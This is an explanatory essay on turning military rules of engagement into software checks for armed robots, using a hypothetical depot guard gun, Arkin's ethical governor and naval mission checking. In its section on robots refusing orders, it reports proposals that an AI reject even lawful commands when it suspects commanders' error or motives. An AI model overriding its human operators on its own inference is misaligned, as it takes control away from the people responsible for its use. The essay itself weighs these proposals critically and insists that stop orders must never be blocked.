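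Marcinko, in *Rules of Engagement as a Security Protocol*, asks whether fully autonomous weapons would need rules of engagement (ROE) separate from those of the human force around them. The two sets could diverge, and the operator might not know which one applied when he ordered a shot and the weapon aimed it. The Lieber Institute's *New Edition of The Commander’s Handbook on the Law of Naval Operations* points out that American policy already requires the people who authorise, direct or operate such weapons to follow the applicable ROE. Separate rules for the weapon would therefore apply in addition to the operator's existing duties.

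In the Lieber Institute's *Rules of Engagement as a Regulatory Framework for Military Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Tobias Vestner of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy proposes using ROE to regulate military AI in general, including software that only advises. He favors ROE because they already combine law with policy and military need, drafters can write them for one mission, and commanders can change them as events develop. ROE could set a zone or a list of tasks for an AI system, require time checks, and fix whether the operator's control is direct, shared or supervisory. They could also specify when the software must flag an unexpected event, when the operator must report it to a superior, and when a commander must consult a lawyer.

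At the depot, Vestner's proposal would mostly add duties for people. The card might require the shift commander to ask her superiors before letting the gun fire under supervision alone, and require the operator to report any kind of alert the robots haven't produced before. The proposal could also cover the program that sorts the operator's alerts, which a weapon-specific rule would probably miss because the program isn't a weapon.

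In November 2024, legal, military and technical experts met in The Hague to test on a fictional case whether numbered ROE could carry instructions for AI. The Asser Institute's *Controlling Military Artificial Intelligence Harnessing Rules of Engagement and Military Directives* (2025) reports that they agreed ROE remain fundamental, but that AI's complexity and unpredictability may call for flexible directives written for the context. This fits the Sanremo model, in which ROE do not give tactical instructions. An order to ignore the robots' labels in fog belongs in a directive because the guard commander can change it within the hour, while a rule may need approval from the capital. The Asser Institute's *Can Rules of Engagement and military directives effectively control military AI?* adds that good control also requires risk assessments and continuing operator training. The workshop participants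 drafted instructions but did not have to follow them on duty, so the exercise could not show whether the instructions work on shift.

Secrecy is a drawback of both proposals. If a government puts its limits on military AI into classified ROE, the public cannot check how strict they are.

### The depot's card as a table of limits

The guard commander first asks for a version of rule 57E, which would let the operator fire on anyone who climbs the fence and ignores a warning. Her superiors refuse because children from the road sometimes climb in after a ball. The card therefore still requires both a warning and hostile intent. The staff list each line of the card and the duties it is based on, and try to find a limit for each that a machine can check.

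| Line | Limit | Does the limit hold the line? |
|---|---|---|
| Stay off the public road | The robots stay inside the fence, and the gun's arc ends short of the road | Yes |
| Follow only current orders | Every permission ends at 06:00 unless the guard commander renews it | Yes |
| Keep an operator in charge of the gun | The gun locks when nobody has logged in at the guardroom | Yes, if operators don't share a login |
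| Jam attacking drones | The jammer works only against drones above the depot | Partly: a lost hobby drone also qualifies |
| Warn before firing | The gun stays locked until ten seconds after a loudspeaker warning | Partly: the person may not have heard it |
| Use no more force than necessary | One burst for each order from the operator | Partly: the operator judges whether the threat is over |
| Spare people on the road | The gun locks while a camera shows anyone behind the target | Partly: the cameras miss people in fog |
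| Fire only at a person who shows hostile intent | None | **No**: the operator judges |
| Spare anyone who surrenders or is wounded | None | **No**: the operator judges |
| Defend the guards against attack | None | **No**: the guards and the operator judge |
| Keep the stores safe and the road open | None | **No**: the guard commander judges |

The last four lines should stay empty. A measurable substitute for hostile intent, such as being inside the fence after 22:00, would also apply to a drunk farm worker looking for a place to sleep. If the staff write the responsible person's name beside the empty line, at least nobody can assume that the software handles it.

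Limits can also conflict. The ten-second lock makes sense for a man walking towards the stores, but it would be disastrous if he were already shooting at a guard. The model cards from Cole and colleagues require a warning only if time and circumstances permit. The operator at the depot therefore needs a way to override the lock in self-defence, and the guard commander should review every override. If operators override the lock every week, either the delay is too long or they have stopped giving warnings.

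### Old maps, late orders and allied rules

A robot can obey its limits and still operate in the wrong place if its map is out of date. If roadworks push traffic ten metres closer to a depot and nobody redraws the map, the gun's arc will then cover a lane of trucks. The gun's log will show no error, so staff will find the problem only if they compare the log with the camera pictures or walk along the fence. Old data misleads human planners too, as it reportedly did before the American strike on a girls' school. Every map and no-strike list needs a date and a named person who keeps it current. The robot also needs an accurate position, because if false satellite signals shift its apparent location by fifty metres, it may leave the depot while reporting that it is inside.

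Another danger is that a changed rule never arrives. Cole and colleagues number their ROE messages in sequence and repeat the complete list of current rules in each message, so a commander needs to keep only the latest. But the opening paragraph of their sample authorisation mistakenly names rule 20C, while the list below it grants 20D, the rule the commander had requested. An officer who reads the whole message will realise which rule headquarters meant, but software that took the number from the first paragraph would load a permission the force already had and omit the new one.

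The guard commander also has to get each change to every robot. If she shortens the patrol route while one of the three robots is out of radio contact behind a concrete store, that robot will keep following the old route. Comparing the version numbers of the rules at the start of each shift would expose the mismatch, though perhaps hours late. Giving each permission an expiry time protects better, because a robot that misses the update eventually loses its permission, but an enemy can then stop the robots by jamming them for longer than the permission lasts. A late restriction can get somebody killed, while a late update that widens a robot's authority only makes the robot less useful for a while. Short expiry times therefore make most sense for permissions to use force.

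Allied forces may each have correct and current rules and still be unable to share a robot. The Sanremo handbook includes a sample matrix for four countries at sea. Two may fire warning shots, one needs permission from higher authority, and one may not fire them. If soldiers from all four took turns at the depot's screen, the gun would need different limits on different shifts. The staff could load the strictest version of every rule, but Cole and colleagues advise against settling for the lowest common denominator. They recommend negotiating and telling partners about any differences that remain. Governments may not go that far. Persi Paoli and Afina (2025), in *The Tactical Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, observe that states harmonise their internal controls on military technology only as far as this brings them a military advantage.

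Two armies could also load the same phrase into their robots and mean different things by it. Some countries, for example, connect "hostile intent" with self-defence and others with accomplishing the mission. A country may also use rule 31D to forbid its troops to identify targets with information from a particular force or source. If that source is an ally's patrol robot, the operator's screen has to show which robot produced each label. Otherwise the operator could unknowingly break the national rule by relying on a label from that robot.

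## Programming rules of engagement as software checks

Once the staff have set limits on place, time and target, engineers encode them as checks that software runs before the gun can fire. Each check is a statement that is true or false at a given moment, such as "the target is inside the fence" or "ten seconds have passed since the warning". Combining these statements is ordinary programming, but determining whether each is true is much harder. Two American research projects have published detailed designs for this kind of software, and both largely assume that the robot's sensors will determine this correctly.

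### Arkin's ethical governor

In 2006 Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, proposed a project to the US Army on making armed robots obey the laws of war and the rules of engagement. He received $300,000 over three years, far less than his earlier defence grants, according to Communications of the ACM. In his 2007 technical report on the design, he recommends building restraint into the robot's behaviour from the start and suppressing any unethical action that its software still generates, according to the abstract in MountainRunner's *Implementation of ethical controls on robots* (2007). He calls the work "very preliminary and subject to major revision" in the report's conclusion, as quoted in Schneier's *Ethics of Autonomous Military Robots* (2008).

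Arkin's group then built the suppressing part, the *ethical governor*, named after the device that keeps a steam engine within safe limits. Arkin, Ulam and Wagner (2012) explain in *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems* that it sits between the software that proposes an action and the hardware that carries it out. If a proposed lethal action (ρ) is in the set of lethal actions that the rules allow (P-ethical), the governor lets it through. If not, the governor replaces it with an acceptable alternative or with the null action (ø), which means doing nothing, and notifies the operator of the rule at stake.

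Every rule in the governor is either a prohibition or an obligation. Prohibitions come from the laws of war and the ROE, while obligations come only from the ROE. The software stores each rule as a record with its type, its origin, a plain-language description, a switch that turns it on or off, and a logical form. For example, the rule that protects cultural sites becomes true when the software has identified a target and that target is close to a cultural landmark. Another part of the program turns sensor data, maps and mission orders into the true-or-false statements that the rules use. It recomputes them each time the robot proposes an action.

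The governor lets the robot fire only if all of these conditions hold, and it checks them in this order:

1. People have authorised lethal force and accepted responsibility for it, and there is a military need (A).
2. The software has identified the target with enough certainty (D).
3. None of the active prohibitions (F1, F2 and so on) is true.
4. At least one of the active obligations (O1, O2 and so on) is true.
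5. The software can find a way to attack that keeps civilian harm acceptably low (C).

As a single expression, this is:

```
fire only if  A and D and not (F1 or F2 or ...) and (O1 or O2 or ...) and C
```

The software blocks an attack if even one prohibition applies, however many obligations favour it. It also requires an obligation to attack, even though an attack that breaks no rule is already lawful. Arkin, Wagner and Duncan (2009), in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, argue that permission alone is inadequate for a machine. A soldier who may lawfully shoot a sleeping enemy can still decide against it, but a robot that fired whenever it had permission would shoot every time. Under their rule, somebody must write down in advance which targets the robot has to attack, and the operator must accept each of these obligations before the mission. Investigators can then trace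 an attack to the people who wrote and accepted the obligation behind it.

If the governor recognises that a target has surrendered or is wounded, it blocks the attack and notifies friendly forces to take a prisoner. If it cannot identify the target with enough certainty, the robot can move to get a better look.

For the last condition, the software searches the available weapons, firing patterns and release positions for a combination that is likely to destroy the target with as little harm to civilians as possible. The prototype rated each target's importance from one to five and looked up how much harm was acceptable at that rating, from none to a high level. The researchers made up these values for the demonstration. In a real system, a person would have to judge in advance how much harm was proportionate, and the software would only look up that person's answer.

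### What the simulations showed

The researchers tested the governor in a simulator with a drone whose control software proposed attacking every enemy it identified. In one scenario, enemy soldiers gather for a funeral inside a zone where the drone may attack. They modelled the scenario loosely on an event in 2006, when American forces declined to bomb a group of Taliban at a funeral. The governor identified the cemetery as a cultural landmark, blocked the attack and reported the reason.

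In another scenario, an enemy convoy stops between a hospital, an apartment building and a taxi. The governor ruled out every release position that would damage either building and chose one of the rest, although the people in the taxi might die. Arkin, Wagner and colleagues later reused this convoy as an example in *Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems*, part of their work for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency.

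Both scenarios show that the program follows its rules when it has the right facts, which the simulation supplied. They provide very little evidence of how it would perform with a real camera, and a handful of scenarios can't establish an error rate. Arkin and colleagues acknowledge that they assume accurate target identification, which was beyond the technology of the time in most situations. They expect robots to eventually identify targets better than people, because robots can carry more kinds of sensor and combine data from many viewpoints. They may be right, but the governor doesn't contribute to that improvement.

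Arkin's group added a separate program for attacks that go wrong. It compares the civilian harm the governor expected with the harm that observers or the robot's sensors report afterwards. If the difference exceeds a set margin, a number that the researchers call "guilt" goes up:

```
guilt = a × (b − t)
```

Here *b* is a weighted total of casualties and damage, *t* is a threshold set for the robot, and *a* is a factor between 0 and 1. As guilt accumulates, the software disables the most destructive weapons first and eventually all of them, and people have to review what happened before the robot can use them again. In the demonstration, a simulated helicopter dropped a guided bomb that was expected to cause no civilian casualties, and ground forces then reported two dead. Locking the depot's gun after an unexpected result would also be a sensible precaution. But this version relies on somebody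 counting the dead correctly. It also uses a smaller *a* for more important missions, so the same deaths count for less.

The word "guilt" makes the program sound human, but the researchers note that the robot feels nothing. Lucas (2013), a military ethicist, asks why engineers should imitate human moral thinking when a machine that works reliably, safely and lawfully would be enough and is much more feasible. Most of the governor fits this more modest aim because it is a list of conditions that a lawyer could read.

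### Overriding the governor

The design of Arkin and colleagues lets an operator reverse the governor's decision in either direction.

| Governor's decision | Operator's override | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Do not fire | Off | The weapon cannot fire |
| Do not fire | On | The weapon can fire |
| May fire | Off | The weapon can fire |
| May fire | On | The weapon cannot fire |

One operator can stop an attack immediately, but allowing an attack that the governor has blocked takes two people, ideally the operator and an immediate superior. The operator must also read and tick off each rule the attack would break, and the system reports the override to higher authorities. Arkin and colleagues suggest that it may be wise to leave out the option to allow blocked attacks.

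In the table, the override reverses whatever the governor has decided, so using it to stop an attack can be dangerous. Suppose an operator sees a child near the target and switches the override on to stop the attack. A second later the cameras detect the child too, and the governor changes its decision to "do not fire". If the override is still on, the weapon can now fire. The paper also describes the stop as setting the permission directly to false, which is safer. Arkin described it to Communications of the ACM as a big red button, separate from the override that allows fire. Engineers should build it that way, so that the stop prevents firing whatever the governor decides.

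Before a mission, another program takes the operator through the rules. The operator logs in with the date of their last training, ticks a box for each obligation, reviews any prohibitions that have changed since then, and types their name to accept responsibility. In the test that Arkin and colleagues report, an experimenter played an inexperienced user, and the program displayed the right rules in two scenarios. The test doesn't show that ticking boxes makes operators more careful, and operators who tick the same boxes before every mission may soon stop reading them.

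### Checking a whole mission before launch

The governor examines each attack as the robot proposes it, whereas Ethical Control, a project at the Naval Postgraduate School in California, checks the entire mission before the robot leaves. Brutzman, Blais and Wu (2020) developed the method for naval operations in *Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems*. Planners first write the orders in a form that both people and machines can read. They then test the orders for logical consistency and finally try them in simulation, repeating the process until the orders are ready.

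A mission consists of a small number of goals. In an example from the Naval Postgraduate School, an underwater robot first searches Area A. If the search succeeds, the robot takes a sample there. If the search fails, it searches Area B. If it can't take the sample, it goes to its recovery position and the mission ends. A commander can read the whole plan on one page and see what the robot will do after each result.

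In *Doctrine and Ethics Compliant Autonomy Using An Ontological Framework*, Brutzman, Blais and colleagues (2022) add a third branch, "constraint", which the robot takes when it recognises that carrying on would break a rule. This branch is separate from failure because the right response is often different. A patrol robot with a broken leg should wait for a mechanic, but one about to cross onto the public road should turn round and continue its patrol inside the fence. A constraint can also make the robot consult a human commander before any use of lethal force.

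Brutzman and Davis point out that grammatically correct orders can still be unsafe, so the project also uses an *ontology*, a formal description of the things in a mission and how they relate. The ontology records which goals a vehicle can carry out and which constraints it can identify. A program can then reason from this information to check whether the vehicles can complete their goals, whether any path through the mission would break a constraint, and whether at least one path could succeed.

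In one demonstration, the Naval Postgraduate School ran the check on a mission to defend a merchant ship from pirates. The program flagged two goals for breaking the rule that a goal can't immediately follow itself. A planner can easily make this mistake while editing a long order, and it is much easier to fix before the mission starts.

The check is weaker on perception. In the Naval Postgraduate School's ontology, a vehicle can identify a constraint if it is technically able to measure what the constraint is about, such as its position or depth. No instrument measures surrender the way a depth gauge measures depth, but if somebody at the depot records that the robots' cameras can measure it, the program will accept the entry and build its proof on it. Brutzman and colleagues acknowledge that they are assuming a robot can interpret its surroundings well enough to notice when it is about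 to break a rule. The school's presentation describes the sea as much less ambiguous than land, so the assumption is probably more reasonable for an underwater robot than for the depot's gun.

Another problem is that the ontology assumes a fact nobody has entered may still be true. If the depot's orders require every armed robot to have a supervisor and the planner forgets to name one, the program may infer that an unnamed supervisor exists and report no error. It may also infer that two names refer to the same thing. Brutzman and colleagues report unexpected conclusions of both kinds and were exploring another checking language to avoid them.

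### One encounter at the depot

The depot's engineers write a short program that keeps the mast gun locked unless a list of conditions is met. An operator still has to order each burst. As an extra safeguard, the staff require the camera software to have detected a possible weapon.

```
LOCK the gun if any of these is true:
    time_now is later than permission_end
    operator_logged_in is false
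    target_inside_fence is false
    person_behind_target is true
    surrender_seen is true
    seconds_since_warning is less than 10
    weapon_score is less than 0.80
    operator_confirms_hostile_intent is false
OTHERWISE unlock for one burst if the operator orders it
SAVE all values
```

At 02:14 a truck driver with a flat tyre walks through a gap in the fence towards the guardroom, the only lit building he can see. He is carrying a wheel brace. The operator plays the warning over the loudspeaker, but the driver has left his engine running and can't make out the words. He keeps walking. The operator sees the label "possible weapon" on the screen and presses the button that confirms hostile intent.

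| Input | Value | Where it comes from | Is it right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| permission_end | 06:00 | The guard commander's entry | Yes |
| operator_logged_in | True | The guardroom login | Yes |
| target_inside_fence | True | The robot's position and camera | Yes |
| person_behind_target | False | The fixed camera | Yes |
| surrender_seen | False | The robot's camera software | Yes |
| seconds_since_warning | 12 | The loudspeaker's log | Yes, but he did not understand it |
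| weapon_score | 0.87 | The robot's camera software | **No**: it is a wheel brace |
| operator_confirms_hostile_intent | True | The operator's button | **No**: the operator relied on the label |

Given these inputs, the program applies its rules correctly to a wrong label and unlocks the gun. A programmer checking the code would not have found the cause of this mistake.

The weapon score and the operator's judgement are not separate safeguards against this mistake if the operator judges by the label, because both then depend on the same camera. Suppose the software mistakes a tool for a weapon once in 20 encounters, and an operator who looked independently would do so equally often. If their errors were unrelated, both would be wrong once in 400 encounters. If the operator follows the label, both are wrong once in 20. The staff could reduce the problem by hiding the label until the operator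 has looked at the fixed camera, which shows a truck with its hazard lights on.

If the operator does fire, the log will show no error, just as it shows none when the map is out of date, so the system should also save the pictures.

The code has another fault that didn't matter on this occasion. It measures the time since the loudspeaker last played a warning, not the time since this person received one. If the operator had warned a boy away from the fence at 01:50, the counter would have stood at 1,440 seconds when the driver arrived, and the gun would have treated the driver as already warned. The card is clear enough to a guard, but the programmer translated it badly. Arkin and colleagues hold both whoever writes the ROE and whoever codes them responsible for the result. Testers could catch this fault by sending two people to the fence, one after the other.

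### Conflicting rules and missing cases

The governor's prohibitions all forbid firing, so the robot can obey every one of them by doing nothing, and they can't contradict each other. A conflict arises only when some other rule requires the robot to act, as in the cemetery, where the drone was required to attack the enemy soldiers but forbidden to attack them there. In Arkin's design, the prohibition always overrides the obligation.

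This is a good default, but it can lead to deaths. Suppose a gunman at the depot is shooting at a guard, and a cyclist is on the road behind the gunman. The program keeps the gun locked to protect the cyclist, and the guard may die. The override for self-defence would let the operator fire, at some risk to the cyclist. Either choice may be defensible, but the guard commander should decide before the shift which the software will support. Ethical Control also needs this decision in advance, because it assumes that the mission plan has settled any conflict between rules. Brutzman and colleagues describe another method of logic programming that can weigh competing ethical priorities, but they suspect its detail would make it harder for commanders to understand.

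Requiring an obligation before a robot can fire helps in cases nobody anticipated, because a robot that meets something new usually has no order to attack it and so holds its fire. A missing prohibition is more dangerous. If nobody has marked a cemetery on the map, a program that treats missing facts as false will conclude that there isn't one, and any prohibition on firing there won't apply.

The depot's code has the same weakness in fog. When the fixed camera can't see the road, its software detects nobody and sets "person_behind_target" to false, just as it would if the road were empty. The engineers should add a third value, "unknown", and keep the gun locked whenever the software returns it. The gun will then stay locked on many foggy nights, so the guard commander will need more guards at the fence.

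Some cases are missing from a robot's rules because the law leaves room for choice. Arkin and colleagues give the example of child soldiers. Shooting a child who is openly hostile may be lawful, but a soldier might look for an alternative. A robot would look for one only if somebody had written that restraint into its rules.

### Asking AI to apply the rules

Hand-written checks cover only the cases programmers foresaw, so some people hope that newer AI can apply the principles behind the checks. A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, could take the ROE in plain words and a description of the scene, and give an answer in a case nobody had listed.

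In 2014, David Omand, a former head of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, chaired a University of Birmingham commission that doubted whether autonomous weapons could tell civilians from fighters or keep civilian harm proportionate. According to the Bulgarian site Vesti.bg, he told The Guardian in 2026 that he had changed his mind because of the accelerating pace of war and the arrival of generative AI. He now believes that a machine with a human on the loop could attack legitimate targets, including people, in a way that reflects sound moral reasoning.

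Omand proposes turning the ethics that armed forces already use into six variables, rather than having machines invent a new one. Before each mission, the operator would set how much each variable matters and enter facts such as the expected share of civilians near the target. The drone would then use these inputs to make decisions too fast for a person to make. He argues that relying on people for these decisions would probably cause far more civilian harm.

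This is close to existing British policy, which accepts that people can control a weapon by setting its operating parameters. When Britain set out a similar approach in 2018, C4ISRNET called it almost a "human-in-the-code" model, because people exercise much of their control when they design and program the weapon.

The way a program combines the six variables can determine whether a drone attacks a target it has not clearly identified. Arkin's governor blocks an attack when the target's identity is in doubt, however valuable the target is. If a program adds weighted scores instead, a high value can make up for the doubt. Suppose military value counts for 60% of the score and certainty of identification for 40%, and the drone attacks at 0.70 or above. A target with the maximum value of 1.0 and a certainty of only 0.3 scores 0.72, so the drone attacks something it has probably misidentified.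 A minimum certainty for every attack would prevent this, and Omand's scheme could include one. Brutzman and colleagues raise a similar objection to robots that pursue numerical rewards, since the reward for completing a mission may outweigh the rules.

Language models would also be harder to inspect. In 2009 Arkin and colleagues advised against using this general kind of machine learning in the parts of their system that apply the rules, because people can read and correct a stored rule. Nobody can read a language model that way, and its answer may change when the same scene is described in different words. It would be safer to have a model draft the checks before the mission and have a lawyer and an engineer correct them. The robot would then run only the corrected version.

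Chris Cole, the director of the campaign group Drone Wars UK, called Omand's position both ridiculous and dangerous. He argues that AI only processes data and can't judge whether a loss of life is proportionate. Omand cites no test results in Vesti.bg's account, so his claim that the technology is ready remains an opinion. A high score on written questions about the ROE wouldn't prove the technology ready, because whoever writes the questions supplies the facts. A model that applied the law perfectly would still give the wrong answer at the depot if the robot wrongly described the driver as an armed man who had ignored a warning.

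### Should a robot refuse an order?

A robot refuses an order when its software keeps the weapon locked after a person has told it to fire. Arkin and colleagues give "an unequivocal yes" when asked whether a lethal robot has a right, or even a responsibility, to refuse an unethical order. They point out that soldiers have to obey only lawful orders. In one of their scenarios, taken from a video, a helicopter crew wounds a man and then receives an order to kill him. A robot that refused could save his life, provided that it recognised he was wounded. Their two-person override weakens this answer because it lets people force the robot to fire after it has refused.

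Grimal and Pollard, in *The Duty to Take Precautions in Hostilities, and the Disobeying of Orders*, want to go further. They propose "robot rules of engagement", a series of separate checks for legal violations and for signs that the commander was acting out of revenge or self-preservation. A future AI could then reject even a lawful order if it found evidence of human error. They note that a soldier in the United States may disobey only a clearly unlawful order, while Germany also requires an order to respect human dignity and serve a military purpose. They argue that commanders may have to use such systems, because the law requires them to take all feasible precautions.

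This requires much more of a machine than keeping a gun locked. A program can check whether a target is inside a boundary, but it would have to guess at a commander's motives. Grimal and Pollard compare their idea to the system that stops an aircraft from stalling when the pilot makes a mistake. They acknowledge that a faulty anti-stall system led to the grounding of Boeing's entire 737 Max fleet in 2019, so their example also shows that it can be dangerous for a machine to wrongly override a person.

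Software that wrongly blocks an order to stop firing is more dangerous than software that wrongly blocks an order to fire. If the depot's gun doesn't fire, the guards still have their rifles, though one of them may get hurt. But if the gun keeps firing, somebody may die before anyone can cut the power. The guard commander can therefore let the software block an order to fire, with an override for self-defence, but the software must never be able to block an order to stop.

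## Rules that depend on human judgement

The depot's staff found no machine limit for hostile intent, surrender or the defence of the guards, so they left those lines of the card to people. The guards also have three legal duties that the card doesn't mention: to recognise when a civilian has joined the fighting, to keep civilian harm proportionate, and to take feasible precautions. Better cameras would help with parts of all six rules, but each also depends on something a camera can't record, such as what a person intends or how much harm is too much.

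### Hostile acts and hostile intent

The Judge Advocate General's Legal Center & School's *Operational Law Handbook* (2020) gives the American definitions. A *hostile act* is an attack or other use of force against US forces, or against other people or property they have orders to protect. *Hostile intent* is the threat of imminent force against any of these. Soldiers use everything they know at the time to judge whether force is imminent, and "imminent" need not mean immediate.

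The hostile-intent rule comes from national rules of engagement, not humanitarian law, as the interview in PHAP's *Hostile intent and civilian protection* points out. In a war between armies, soldiers may not need it. Once the proper authority has declared a force hostile, American troops may attack its members for belonging to it, whatever they are doing. The Department of Defense's *DoD Law of War Manual* (2015) quotes a training example in which a soldier may shoot an unarmed enemy soldier who only stares at him, which the depot's card would not allow.

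To judge intent, a guard looks at a person's hands, speed and direction, and draws on what he knows about the area. He can also do something to see how the person reacts. American troops at checkpoints learned to shout, dazzle the driver with a light, show their weapons, and look again before shooting. A robot could shout, flash a light and measure whether the car slowed down, but if the car kept coming, it couldn't tell why. *Tackling Tough Calls* (Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic, 2016) lists several innocent reasons that soldiers described to the clinic: faulty brakes, a loud radio, missing glasses, a pregnant woman on her way to hospital. A robot's sensors might not distinguish any of these drivers from a suicide bomber.

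A hostile act is easier to detect than hostile intent because a gunshot, for example, makes a flash and a noise. The robot still has to work out who fired and whether the shot was a guard's warning.

### Surrender and wounds

Soldiers may not attack anyone who is surrendering or who is unable to fight because of wounds or sickness. There is no agreed way to surrender. France and Belgium treat a white flag as surrender, while the United States and Canada treat it as an offer to talk, according to *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025), a position paper by the International Committee of the Red Cross.

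A human guard can judge from the setting whether a man is surrendering, and can order him to step away from his rifle and see whether he obeys. A camera can measure the position of the man's arms and perhaps find the rifle on the ground, but the ICRC warns that laying down a rifle and preparing to shoulder it may look similar in sensor data. Wounded soldiers are even harder to recognise. An unconscious soldier may lie as still as a sniper, another may wave incoherently in pain, and a third may crawl towards the enemy for medical help, as an attacker might also do.

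Using many weapons that can't recognise these signs could kill everyone in an enemy unit, including those who had stopped fighting. The ICRC argues that this may violate the ban on denying quarter, which means fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors.

### Civilians who join the fighting

Civilians lose their protection from attack only while they take a direct part in hostilities. In one of the ICRC's examples, which could have happened at the depot, a civilian steals weapons from a military base. He keeps his protection if he wants them for personal gain, but if he is stealing them to help the enemy, soldiers may attack him for as long as he is taking part.

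The robots' cameras would record the same man carrying the same crate in both cases. A guard might recognise him, question him or find out who was waiting in the truck. Often the guard wouldn't know the man's motive either, and when there is doubt the law presumes that a person is a civilian. Software can apply that presumption only if it can detect doubt, and a confidence score doesn't measure this, because a score of 0.95 for "person carrying crate" doesn't indicate why he is carrying it.

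### Proportionality and precautions

An attack is disproportionate if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Suppose a drone approaches the depot while a bus is on the road, and shooting at the drone could drop wreckage on the bus. If the drone is about to bomb the ammunition store, the guard commander may accept that risk, but if it only carries a camera, she probably shouldn't. The ICRC also counts foreseeable indirect harm, such as a clinic losing power after wreckage cuts a cable. Sensors can count vehicles and estimate the drone's course, but they may not show what it is carrying, and they can't determine how many passengers' lives the depot is worth. For that judgement, a program can only look up a value that somebody chose in advance, as Arkin's ethical governor did.

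The duty to take precautions requires an attacker to do everything *feasible*, meaning practically possible in the circumstances, to verify the target, reduce civilian harm, and cancel the attack if it turns out to be unlawful. The attacker must also give civilians an effective warning where circumstances permit. Software can log that a warning played and detect an approaching bus. But to judge feasibility, a commander has to consider what else she could do, such as closing the road or sending a guard, whereas a robot would be limited to the options somebody had programmed.

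The ICRC adds that choosing an autonomous weapon does not excuse skipping a precaution. If the mast gun would fire too quickly for anyone to intervene, and a guard with a rifle could do the job and still be able to stop, the law may require using the guard instead.

### Self-defence

American commanders always have the right and the duty to defend their units against a hostile act or hostile intent. Forces should try to calm the situation if time permits, though the rules don't require it. They should use no more force than a decisive response needs. A guard under fire considers who is in danger and whether the threat has ended. Microphones and cameras can locate the shot and record the damage, but they don't establish whether the gunman is still a threat.

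Self-defence by a robot is another problem because the robot is property. The American definition of a hostile act includes force used directly to impede a unit's mission. Read literally, it might cover a teenager who tackles a patrol robot and throws a blanket over it. The guard commander should decide in advance that damage to an unmanned robot never justifies shooting anyone.

Engineers also need to know which legal rule they are encoding, because a programmer who copied the US military's standing rules of engagement would also copy a confusion about self-defence. The Lieber Institute's *Understanding Self-Defense and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2021) argues that many American soldiers and military lawyers wrongly treat individual self-defence as the legal basis for using force in a war, partly because the standing rules apply a single standard to everyone targeted because of their conduct.

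### What the ICRC would ban and restrict

The ICRC bases its position on the fact that the person who activates an autonomous weapon doesn't know exactly whom or what it will hit, or when and where. It argues that each attack begins at activation, the last point at which a person must act. Before switching the weapon on, the user therefore has to be satisfied that any strike it might make would be lawful, wherever and whenever it happens.

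From this the ICRC derives two bans that it wants in a new treaty. One covers weapons whose effects a user can't understand, predict and explain, which it thinks would probably include weapons that use machine learning and some swarms. The other covers autonomous weapons designed or used to attack people. For those that remain, it wants these restrictions:

- They may attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars, and not, for instance, a civilian truck that soldiers have borrowed.
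- Users must limit how long the weapons operate, how large an area they cover and how many times they attack.
- Users may activate them only where there are no civilians or civilian objects.
- A person must be able to supervise them and switch them off in time, as far as feasible. Where this isn't feasible, the weapon must destroy or neutralise itself.

Under these rules, the depot could never let the gun fire at intruders by itself. It also couldn't let the gun fire automatically at drones while there was traffic on the road. The paper doesn't cover the depot's present arrangement, because an operator selects every target and the ICRC excludes software that only advises people.

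These are proposals, though the ICRC believes that existing law already supports many of them. It acknowledges that states disagree about what that law requires. There is a good precedent for acting early, since states banned blinding lasers before anyone had fielded them. The ban on anti-personnel mines came after the mines had caused enormous harm.

### Must a person make the judgement?

The ICRC holds that people must apply the law, but states are less united, according to *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac, 2021), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). Some duties indisputably fall on people. The International Criminal Court can try only human beings for war crimes, and the treaty rule on precautions addresses "those who plan or decide upon an attack". States also agreed in 2019 that people must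 remain responsible for decisions to use weapons.

Being responsible for a decision is different from making every judgement behind it. Boulanin and colleagues describe one group of states and experts who think the law requires people to make the judgements themselves. Another group thinks the law is mainly meant to prevent unlawful harm, so a machine may do anything it can do well enough. A third position is that people remain legally responsible but may rely on machines, or are even expected to, where this would reduce harm.

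If a future robot could recognise surrender as reliably as an experienced sergeant, the second group would probably let it act on that ability, but the first group would still object. Test results alone can't settle this disagreement. The practical difference is smaller for today's weapons, because both groups expect the user to foresee whether the weapon will cause unlawful harm.

States also disagree about whether one commander must make the judgement or whether a chain of planners, operators and engineers can share it. The SIPRI study concludes that there is no general answer to how much human involvement the law requires. This is another reason for the depot to write one person's name beside each line that the software can't check.

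### Soldiers make these mistakes too

A fair comparison has to include human mistakes. Checkpoint and convoy incidents, searches and air strikes by American, allied and Afghan government forces killed 2,050 civilians in Afghanistan from 2008 to 2013, according to UN figures compiled by the Harvard clinic. That was about 70% of the civilian deaths the UN attributed to those forces. Nobody has published how many of these deaths resulted from misread intent, but a 2013 Pentagon study called misidentification the main cause of civilian casualties in Afghanistan and traced it largely to mistaken perceptions of hostile intent.

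Stricter rules can also put soldiers at risk. GPPi's *When Looks Could Kill* (2017) reports that most European countries interpret self-defence more narrowly than the United States, which can leave their soldiers unable to respond to ambiguous threats. One British soldier thought this made his comrades much more likely to be killed.

The United States argued in *Implementing International Humanitarian Law in the Use of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2019) that autonomy could reduce civilian casualties and make incidents easier to investigate. The defence research organisation CNA (2018) proposed that international talks focus on preventing inadvertent attacks rather than on the process of human control. If robots did kill fewer civilians by mistake, it would be hard to justify putting that process first.

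However, there appears to be no public error rate for armed robots judging intent in real encounters, so nobody can yet make that comparison. Many of the checkpoint mistakes came from missing information, and a robot that didn't know the driver's brakes were faulty would be no better placed than the soldier. Human performance can also improve. NATO's force in Afghanistan credited its prevention measures with an 83% fall between 2008 and 2014 in the civilian casualties it caused, although the withdrawal of troops also changed the fighting. A robot should therefore have to outperform soldiers who have good training and clear orders.

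### A robot can wait

Waiting to be sure of a threat may get a soldier killed but may only damage a robot. The United States' *Agenda item 5(d)* (2020) lists less need for immediate fire in self-defence among the possible benefits of autonomy. This is probably the best argument for putting robots at checkpoints. A robot could stop a car fifty metres ahead of the soldiers and give the driver time to explain.

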